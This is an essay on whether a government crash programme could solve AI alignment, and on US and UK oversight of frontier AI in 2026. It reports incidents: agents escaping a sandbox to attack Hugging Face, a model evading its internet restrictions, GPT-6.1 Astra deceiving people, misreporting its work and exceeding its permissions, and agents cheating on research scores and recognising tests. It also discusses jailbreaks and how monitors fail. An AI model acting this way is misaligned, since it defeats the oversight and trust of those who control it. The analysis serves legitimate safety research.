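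Success in one state programme is more likely to carry over to another when it depends on a few organisations that the state can pay or command. Building large data centres fits this description, as does training a bigger model by methods that already work. The American government's record is reasonable evidence that it could pay for both. It is much weaker evidence that the government could get millions of users to follow rules, where the pandemic response of 2020 is more relevant than the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. Even for training, the people with recent experience work for the AI companies, so a government project would benefit from that experience only if it hired them or left much of the work with their employers.

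## Whether a crash programme could solve alignment

A government with enough money could probably train a larger AI model by methods that already work. But nobody knows how hard it is to align the model, that is, to get it to do what people intend. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the possible levels of difficulty on a scale that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and "P versus NP" (an open question in mathematics), to impossible.

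A crash programme makes most sense if alignment is like Apollo, where a state that hires enough people and gives them one goal may succeed. If alignment is like the steam engine, engineers will improve it bit by bit as they build and sell AI systems. If it is like P versus NP, which mathematicians have failed to solve since 1971, hiring 100,000 people would not help much, because a solution requires a new idea.

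Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a centralised project should prioritise finding out how hard alignment is. She would count it as a bad sign if developers struggled to stop models from deceiving people or exploiting flaws in their tests, and as a good sign if the remedies kept working as models grew; both signs appeared in 2026.

### Three rules for technical fixes

In December 2008 Richard Nelson, who had written about the Moon and the ghetto, published an article in *Nature* with Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University. They proposed three rules for recognising a problem that technology can fix, according to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*:

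1. The technology must itself contain most of the link between the cause of the problem and its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.

Their example of success was vaccination. A vaccine works in a child's body even if the health system is badly run. People can see whether the disease goes away, and researchers have been improving the same basic technique for more than two centuries. Their contrasting example was teaching children to read, which depends on far more than the method, and no method has won lasting general acceptance despite a century of research.

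*The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls vaccines an exception because few fields get such clear feedback. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, adds that scientists had spent decades studying the messenger RNA technology behind some Covid-19 vaccines. Operation Warp Speed therefore accelerated the last stage of a long effort.

The rules indicate only how likely technical progress is. In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz point out that Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no theory to guide him and no standard technique to improve. They conclude that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress, but help a government screen out unpromising routes.

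The atomic bomb and the Moon landing satisfy the rules fairly well, and alignment satisfies them only in part.

| Rule | Atomic bomb | Moon landing | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix contains the link from cause to effect | Yes | Yes | Partly, since training changes behaviour but nobody can fully explain how |
| Clear criteria show success | Yes | Yes | For some known failures, but not for conduct when nobody is watching |
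| Research improves an existing core | Partly | Yes | For today's models, perhaps not for superintelligence |

Physicists understood the link from cause to effect so well that the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing that design first. The technical core was less complete. Nobody had run a nuclear reactor until December 1942, so the Manhattan Project had to create much of its core as it went along, whereas Apollo started with military rockets that already flew. The bomb passes only as a way of destroying a city. It would do much worse as a way of keeping the peace after 1945, because its effects then depended on what the Soviet Union did.

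Alignment resembles vaccination in that users don't need to learn anything. Once developers have trained a good habit into a model's weights, every copy has it. But developers cannot point to the part of the weights that makes a model honest. If a model stops lying in tests, they cannot easily tell whether training has removed the tendency to lie or has only taught the model to recognise when it would be caught.

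Alignment already has some established methods. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, developers shape its behaviour through post-training. In one common method, they repeatedly give the model two answers to the same question and train it to favour the one that people marked as better. Thousands of engineers now know how to do this. It is unknown whether the same methods would work on a system that understands the questions better than the people marking the answers.

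### What a passed test shows

Observers of Trinity, the test of the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, could see that it had worked. As the blast wave arrived, Enrico Fermi dropped scraps of paper, measured how far they moved and estimated that the explosion equalled 10,000 tons of TNT. The true figure was at least twice that. Although his estimate was rough, he did not have to consider whether the bomb behaved differently when observed, as an AI system might.

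An alignment test measures how a system behaves during the test, so an honest system can get the same score as one that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. Models increasingly recognise tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13 per cent of its automated test conversations.

Developers cannot safely test a very capable system by putting it in a situation where it could do real harm and seeing what it does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that researchers therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and measurements of a model's internal workings. Somebody then has to judge how much the substitutes reveal about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues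 call this a "fuzzy" task because experts can reasonably disagree about the answer, unlike a "crisp" task such as proving a theorem, where the proof is either valid or not.

Adding more tests helps less than it seems to. Suppose that a dangerous system has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of five tests. The number is invented. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance that it passes all five is

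0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. But if the system passes because it can recognise a test, it will probably recognise all five, and the chance stays close to 20 per cent. The developers see five passes either way. To know how much comfort to take from them, they would have to know why the system passed.

Other sciences have long tolerated poor judgement. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that science usually recovers by trying things and finding out that they fail. The mistake about the aether hurt nobody, but developers who wrongly believed a superintelligence was safe could release it.

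A method for reading a model's aims directly from its weights would be the closest equivalent to the Trinity test. Researchers have made some progress, but Dario Amodei estimates that they understand about 3 per cent of what happens inside a model.

### Automated alignment research

The most encouraging evidence came from Anthropic in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of alignment research, using ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents outperformed people on one open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

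For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small AI model for about 30 minutes, received a score and posted the result where the other agents could build on it.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. For a single test,

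share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.5 to 0.8 would have closed 60 per cent of the gap (0.3 / 0.5). Each failure had three to five such tests, and the agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed (the nth root of the product of n shares). A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easy tests.

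Chen and colleagues had another AI system read the code of every method before it ran and block any method that used the test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. They rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. The original version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026) gives the share of each that the winning methods closed.

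| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success and ignores what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it has reason to think false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request because of a trick in the wording | 67% |
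| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain needless advantages | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

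The best methods also improved results on the hidden tests for all ten failures, and they kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a good sign, though even the larger models were tiny compared with frontier models. Hidden tests and variety mattered because agents that trained against only one test found methods that did not generalise.

Anthropic compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

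The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing how they scored, while the agents made about 150 attempts per failure and the team reported the best, so luck will have raised the agents' scores. On deception, the six human ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, against 85 per cent for the agents over several runs. But the best human idea did much better than that average, and Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over it at about 20 per cent. The team also notes that researchers at leading companies might have done better than its volunteers.

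Another experiment came closer to what a crash programme would need. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its normal alignment training. In about 60 hours the agents tried over 50 sets of training examples, and the best set closed 65 per cent of the gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72 per cent in the released version of Opus 4.8.

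This result is less impressive than it looks. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general ability, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model could align a much more capable one. The agents were also working directly to improve their score on Petri, an automated audit that simulates difficult conversations, so Petri was no longer the independent check it had been in the main experiments.

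A monitoring system flagged cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a test or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. But the monitor relied partly on agents writing down their reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their cheating so openly.

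Chen and colleagues also note that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They add that some failures are so new or rare that nobody has written a test for them, which leaves the agents with no test result to improve. Others may appear only during work that lasts days, so each attempt would take much longer than 30 minutes, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The later version of the study has a more modest title, which drops "reliably" and specifies "well-characterized" failures.

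Bowkis and colleagues worry about failures that nobody can measure well. Many plans for aligning superintelligence have each generation of AI help align the next, with people handing over more and more of the research. They argue that this could go badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. Agents learn from human approval, so the mistakes that remain are the ones human reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, one might give a secret test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so agreement among a thousand copies may be much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent reviewers.

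This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and some of it applies to human researchers as well. The argument doesn't conflict with Anthropic's findings, because Chen and colleagues chose failures with clear tests partly to avoid the problem it describes. If most dangerous behaviour turns out to be measurable in advance, a state with many computers could make rapid progress, but if the most dangerous behaviour appears only when a system can get away with it, more agents would mainly produce more reports that look convincing.

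### What governments spend on alignment

No government has yet tried a crash programme for alignment. The UK AI Security Institute launched the best-known public fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with over £15 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and Canadian and Australian public bodies.

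On 20 February the UK government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Each project receives between £50,000 and £1 million, plus access to computing power. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another supports economists at Yale and MIT applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. A third funds Stanford physicists working to make the results of training more predictable.

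The UK AI Security Institute had said that applications for the next round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. By August, however, it said on the project's page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Such a change could affect a researcher's decision about whether to make a career of alignment.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky research, has a separate £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It aims to replace testing with proof. Engineers would write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, together with a precise statement of what must never happen to it. Before an AI system could control the grid, it would have to supply a proof that its plan kept within those limits, and a simple program would check the proof. This would satisfy the rule about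 clear criteria, because the program would accept only a valid proof. But a proof is only as reliable as the model behind it, and nobody has a mathematical model of everything an agent might meet on the internet.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran a programme of about $20 million on safe machine learning, partly funded by philanthropists. All these sums are small. The two British programmes together come to less than 1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture, plans to spend roughly $100 billion a year, a rate that would use up the whole Alignment Project fund in a little over three hours.

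Each attempt in Anthropic's study needed only a single chip for half an hour. A larger budget could let researchers run such experiments on much bigger models and for much longer. This work does seem to be limited by resources, and universities rarely have enough computing power for it. Researchers seem to lack ideas, rather than resources, for judging a system cleverer than its examiners, and Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress on that problem despite considerable effort.

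### Hugging Face and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI already has much of what a crash programme would assemble: money, talented staff, enormous computing power and a single management. Its agents still broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

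METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the exercise scored them rather than steal the answers. The incident is therefore especially relevant to the rule about clear criteria. Unlike a bomb, an agent trained to achieve high scores may treat the system that measures it as part of the problem to solve, and a more capable agent will be better at finding a way into it. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, later investigations found that OpenAI's agents had used similar methods on systems belonging to the United Nations and the Australian government.

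In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

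Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model also suffered less from "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Users want an agent that keeps trying when the obvious approach fails, but the Hugging Face agents showed the same persistence. Making a model more useful can therefore make it harder to align, even when the same people are responsible for both.

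In a separate case on 20 September, a different OpenAI model got round its internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and much other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

These cases are good evidence that building capacity does not in itself produce reliable behaviour. Hastings-Woodhouse considers them a bad sign because a newer model deceived people more than the one before it. They are weaker evidence about a crash programme for alignment, because OpenAI was running a programme to build and sell AI. A state project that put most of its computing power into alignment might do better, but it would need unusual discipline because its leaders would be under pressure to win a race.

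Defenders of the current approach can also say that the tests worked, since OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld the model from the public and planned to train it further. But testers could find these faults because the model showed them during testing.

### Errors that nobody can correct

Even if alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, attempts to solve it could end in disaster. Engineers usually learn from failure, including in crash programmes. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft's hatch, changed the cabin air used on the launch pad and removed much of the flammable material. The next crew flew 21 months later. The deaths were terrible, but the programme could continue and use what it had learned.

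Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers could take this approach with AI systems more powerful than people, because losing control of one would be irreversible. An engineering project that is very good, but not perfect, can then be too risky. Suppose that a state project has a 95 per cent chance of aligning each new generation of its systems, and that it builds ten generations. If it can repair every failure, it will have a few bad months and then carry on. If any failure is final, its chance of getting through all ten is

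0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Even with a 99 per cent chance of success for each generation, the project would have roughly a one in ten chance of ending in disaster. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a level of skill that is excellent in one field can be inadequate in another.

The strength of this argument depends on whether warning signs come before serious errors. The incidents of 2026 were all recoverable, and they gave developers a great deal to study. If failures grow gradually worse as systems become more capable, a careful project could stop in time. Optimists also expect that methods that work on weaker systems will usually work on slightly stronger ones, and Anthropic's results on larger models partly support this.

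Pessimists reply that a system has no reason to misbehave openly until it can get away with it. The last warnings would then be the least reliable, because monitors could not distinguish a model that can defeat them from one that is hiding nothing. Nobody has tested this on a system powerful enough to settle the question, and a failed test might itself be the disaster. A longer lead over rivals would allow time to fix recoverable errors, but it would help much less with errors that nobody notices.

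### Targets that a government could fund

Some people who worry about AI think governments can do little useful alignment work until somebody finds clear standards to apply. In their view, officials cannot tell promising research from useless research labelled as safety work, especially when experts disagree. But they think agencies such as DARPA can do well when they have a definite target.

Past programmes partly support the view that governments are poor judges of which research to back. Japan's Fifth Generation project committed itself to logic programming, but later advances in AI came mostly from other methods. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme backed a plan that depended on discoveries nobody had made. But a government can hire people to judge research for it. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies. For the Alignment Project,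 it received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It funded about one application in 13.

That process is sound, but it is too early to know whether the chosen projects are good. Their variety is reassuring because it suggests that the institute did not claim to know which approach would work. The argument about governments therefore seems too strong. Governments can fund a wide range of uncertain research if they let experts choose the projects and accept that much of the work will fail. They are less likely to succeed when they pick one approach and set a deadline, unless the target is clear.

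Several parts of alignment could supply such targets now. One is how agents behave when a task is impossible, as OpenAI's designers believed the Hugging Face exercise to be. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of cases. A state could offer a large prize for a training method that brings such rates close to zero on tasks the competitors have never seen, without making the model give up on difficult tasks it could do.

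Honest reporting is another good candidate. A computer can log everything an agent does, so an examiner can compare the log with the agent's account. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on this point. An examiner could also use the logs to check whether an agent stayed within its permissions, if whoever set the task had written the permissions down clearly.

A government could also fund better methods for finding faults in models. To test these methods, one team could secretly train a fault into a model, such as a habit of sabotaging a certain kind of code, and other teams could try to find it. The first team knows what the fault is, so it can tell whether the others succeeded. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but a method that misses planted faults should not be trusted. Chen and colleagues suggest a related project, a system that predicts which new failures the next generation of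 models will show. Researchers could check its predictions against generations that already exist.

Containment offers some of the clearest targets for a crash programme, though it does not give a system the right goals. Officials could fund sandboxes that withstand large groups of cooperating agents, and monitoring that stops a run in seconds instead of two and a half hours.

The state would have to keep the tests secret and replace them regularly, because developers who know a test tend to train for it. Anthropic's experiments needed several different tests of each failure before improvements carried over to a new test. Writing such tests is unglamorous, and each company gains from tests that others pay for, so public money could make a difference quite quickly.

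Nobody can yet set a target of this kind for the most important judgement, whether a system more capable than its examiners is safe, because no answer exists to check that judgement against. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible approaches. Researchers could train AI systems on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they cannot, or they could break a difficult judgement into smaller pieces that people can check. Neither works reliably yet. Sarewitz advises governments to present research of this sort as a long exploration with a significant chance of failure, which the head of a crash programme would find difficult to tell Congress.

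## What governments can do about frontier AI today

Nobody yet knows how to judge an AI system more capable than its examiners, but governments have to deal with the systems companies are building and selling now. This work has five parts: seeing what companies are building, judging whether it is dangerous, deciding what to do about it, enforcing the decision, and correcting rules that fail.

A government may have the legal authority to stop an AI model without knowing which model to stop, or it may employ excellent testers but have no power to act on their findings. In 2026 the United States was closer to the first position and the United Kingdom to the second.

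### The United States as builder and as governor

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories, is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where AI agents would propose hypotheses and help run experiments. Trump gave the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists 15 federal agencies as partners. Companies also joined quickly, with Nvidia, Google and OpenAI among the 24 firms at the first official meeting that December, as Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*.

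The Energy Department announced more than $320 million for the mission in December 2025. That is less than 2 per cent of the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost, although the mission also uses laboratories and supercomputers that the department already pays for. The mission's goal is scientific discovery, and private companies still build the most capable models, so it is not the project Aschenbrenner forecast.

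CAISSI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier AI, has a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' November 2026 account *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would therefore be about $80 million. The money announced for the Genesis Mission in a single month would fund CAISSI for 32 years.

CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since also served as CAISSI's acting director. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

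The government's two roles differ less than their budgets suggest, because testing a model costs much less than equipping a laboratory. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, also tests AI models, and its budget is secret. A small team can also find a great deal. In 2025 CAISSI, then called CAISI, discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but the government's testers combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent and took control in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said it repaired the flaws within one business day.

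Publishing evaluations lets people outside government use and check them. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. Businesses could use this result to choose a model, and other researchers could look for errors in it. If CAISI kept such work secret, it could help only officials and the company concerned.

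Outside checks are especially useful because methods for testing agents are immature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that when an agent booked a flight, for example, testers used to check only whether the booking was correct and could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. There is no standard process yet for testing agents, even on simple tasks like this one.

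### Review before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created his administration's first process for examining frontier models before their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how it works. The NSA and other agencies develop secret tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. A model that exceeds a certain level of capability on these tests becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before its public release.

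According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the review period from 90 days to 30. A month is probably enough to run a large set of automated hacking tests, but it gives testers much less time to study how a model behaves over weeks of work or to follow up a strange result.

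Companies do not have to take part, but lawyers still saw the order as a substantial change. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the secret benchmarks and the review period as real institutional machinery. A future Congress could make the review compulsory without having to develop the tests first.

The Congressional Research Service identified several gaps in Trump's order, including that major developers might decline to participate or that officials might define covered models too narrowly. The order also relied on existing budgets, so it was unclear how agencies would pay for the extra work. The briefing also noted a broader change in focus. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded, dealt with AI safety, including whether models act in line with human values, while Trump's order mostly concerns security.

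That change affects what the reviewers can learn. A test of hacking ability measures what a model can do when someone asks it to hack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had this ability, but the attack happened because they used it in a way nobody had authorised. A reviewer who measured only their skill would learn that criminals could use them to do harm, but might miss that they were also dangerous when OpenAI was using them.

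The administration finished the details of the process by its 1 August deadline but declined to disclose them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official confirmed only that a meeting with companies would follow (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The document was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

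The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since both hackers and developers could exploit them, but this reason does not apply to the rest of the document. Officials could publish how they choose trusted partners and what happens to a model that alarms the testers, and this would not help anyone pass the test.

Mingyan Liu makes a related criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The conflict of interest is milder than in the Atomic Energy Commission's dual role, since the NSA does not sell AI. But the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which wants the best models for its own use. Three days after the June order, Trump told the national security agencies to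 make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

Liu would give the assessment to research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. The security agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for trusted partners. These changes would add some delay, but they would make a single agency's mistake easier to notice.

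### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, including Claude Fable 5, from all its users after the Commerce Department used export controls to issue an order about foreign nationals. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which supports the partisan account of the order.

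Export law suits this kind of intervention. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad, and American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Officials therefore did not need to persuade Congress or prove in court that the model had hurt anyone. One of the richest AI companies in the world withdrew a product because the government told it to, an exception to Mann's observation that democracies are feeble against dominant companies.

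The American government clearly has the authority to act, but it is less clear that it has the knowledge to act well. A user's nationality is a poor guide to the danger. An American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one, while a foreign hospital might have used it to repair its own computers. Officials who knew the model well might have blocked only its most dangerous functions, allowed access to customers whose identity the company had checked, or concluded that a full suspension was right. Deciding when to end a suspension also requires judging whether the company has reduced the danger, which export law does not settle.

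The suspension also affects the voluntary review. A company might now hesitate to show a powerful new model to officials who could take it off the market, but it might also expect harsher treatment if it hid the model and they found out later. The briefing for Congress raised this question of compliance but did not answer it.

An AI regulator could promise leniency to companies that report trouble early, as the American aviation regulator does for pilots. Pilots can report their own safety mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty if the mistake was accidental and the pilot reported it within ten days. The regulator learns about dangers it would otherwise miss, and it still punishes deliberate violations.

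### Self-policing with deadlines

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. On the same day Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI therefore became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

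The accord had few public details at first. On 3 December officials and representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on some dates, which appear in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should announce how it will introduce internal controls.
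- By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have met to review compliance.

The controls are meant partly to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This directly addresses the failure at Hugging Face, which the June order largely ignored. Public deadlines also help, because journalists and members of Congress can ask in January which companies missed them.

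But an auditor who starts work at the end of December will have only about a month to understand a company's models before the board committee meets. The companies also choose the auditors, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' implementation.

Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That started a 120-day period for its own report, which should reach the president around 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability",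 so it could return the government's attention to how models behave.

The charter asks the group to consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting, members agreed to develop ways for laboratories to give early warnings but did not discuss new laws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Some Democrats in Congress doubt that the group can achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

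Clayton has said that the way regulators manage risk in banks and financial markets could be a guide for AI. The comparison is promising, but American bank supervisors rely on legal powers to demand confidential records, examine a bank without its consent, and order it to change a dangerous practice. If the task force adopts the financial model without these powers, it will leave out the more useful part.

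Some American rules are legally binding, but states made them. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. This requirement matters because the Hugging Face attack began inside a company's own test. The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is small for companies of this size. The federal government may also try to block the law, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

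### Whether American capacity is getting weaker

CAISSI's officials have recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit, so the exact arrangement is uncertain.

Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, thinks the appointment of Clayton and a senior Pentagon official to the task force favours secrecy and presidential discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An October 2026 Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, calls for the government to rebuild its expertise immediately.

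Others think the unit could benefit from its closeness to the president. A small office inside a large department is easy to ignore, but one that briefs the White House could get more money and help from other agencies. The Manhattan Project depended on a few people with direct access to Roosevelt. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which is some evidence that companies value its tests.

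The government could leave most of the testing to others. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. He said the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. Governments already treat company accounts this way, and the same arrangement would let a small agency supervise a large industry.

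The optimistic readings depend on conditions that had not been met by early December. Closeness to the president helps only if it brings money, staff and a permanent director, and none of these had been announced. Auditors can do most of the work only if somebody in government knows enough to recognise a bad audit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, wondered what role government testing would play if companies were setting up their own evaluators. The best answer is that government testers would check the auditors' work on a sample of models, which CAISSI could do if its staff stayed.

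The critics' strongest argument is about publication. Closer reporting to the White House might bring CAISI more money or more political interference, and outsiders could not tell which while CAISI published nothing. An independent statistics office is a partial model, because it can work closely with the government and still publish on a fixed schedule that ministers cannot change.

### British testers without legal power

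UK AISI has the best public record of any government body that tests frontier AI. In December 2025 it reported that it had tested more than 30 models and found a "universal jailbreak" for every system whose safeguards it had examined. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer almost any harmful request in some area. But finding one had become harder. The time its experts needed to get round the biological safeguards rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Government testing can therefore show how well safeguards work, which the public cannot learn from a developer's statement that its model has them.

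The institute has also found faults that developers had missed. OpenAI let it test the protections that are supposed to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. In September 2025 the company said this work had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes. The testers had unusual access, including early versions of the safeguards and models with some protections switched off. They needed this access to work out which layer of protection had failed.

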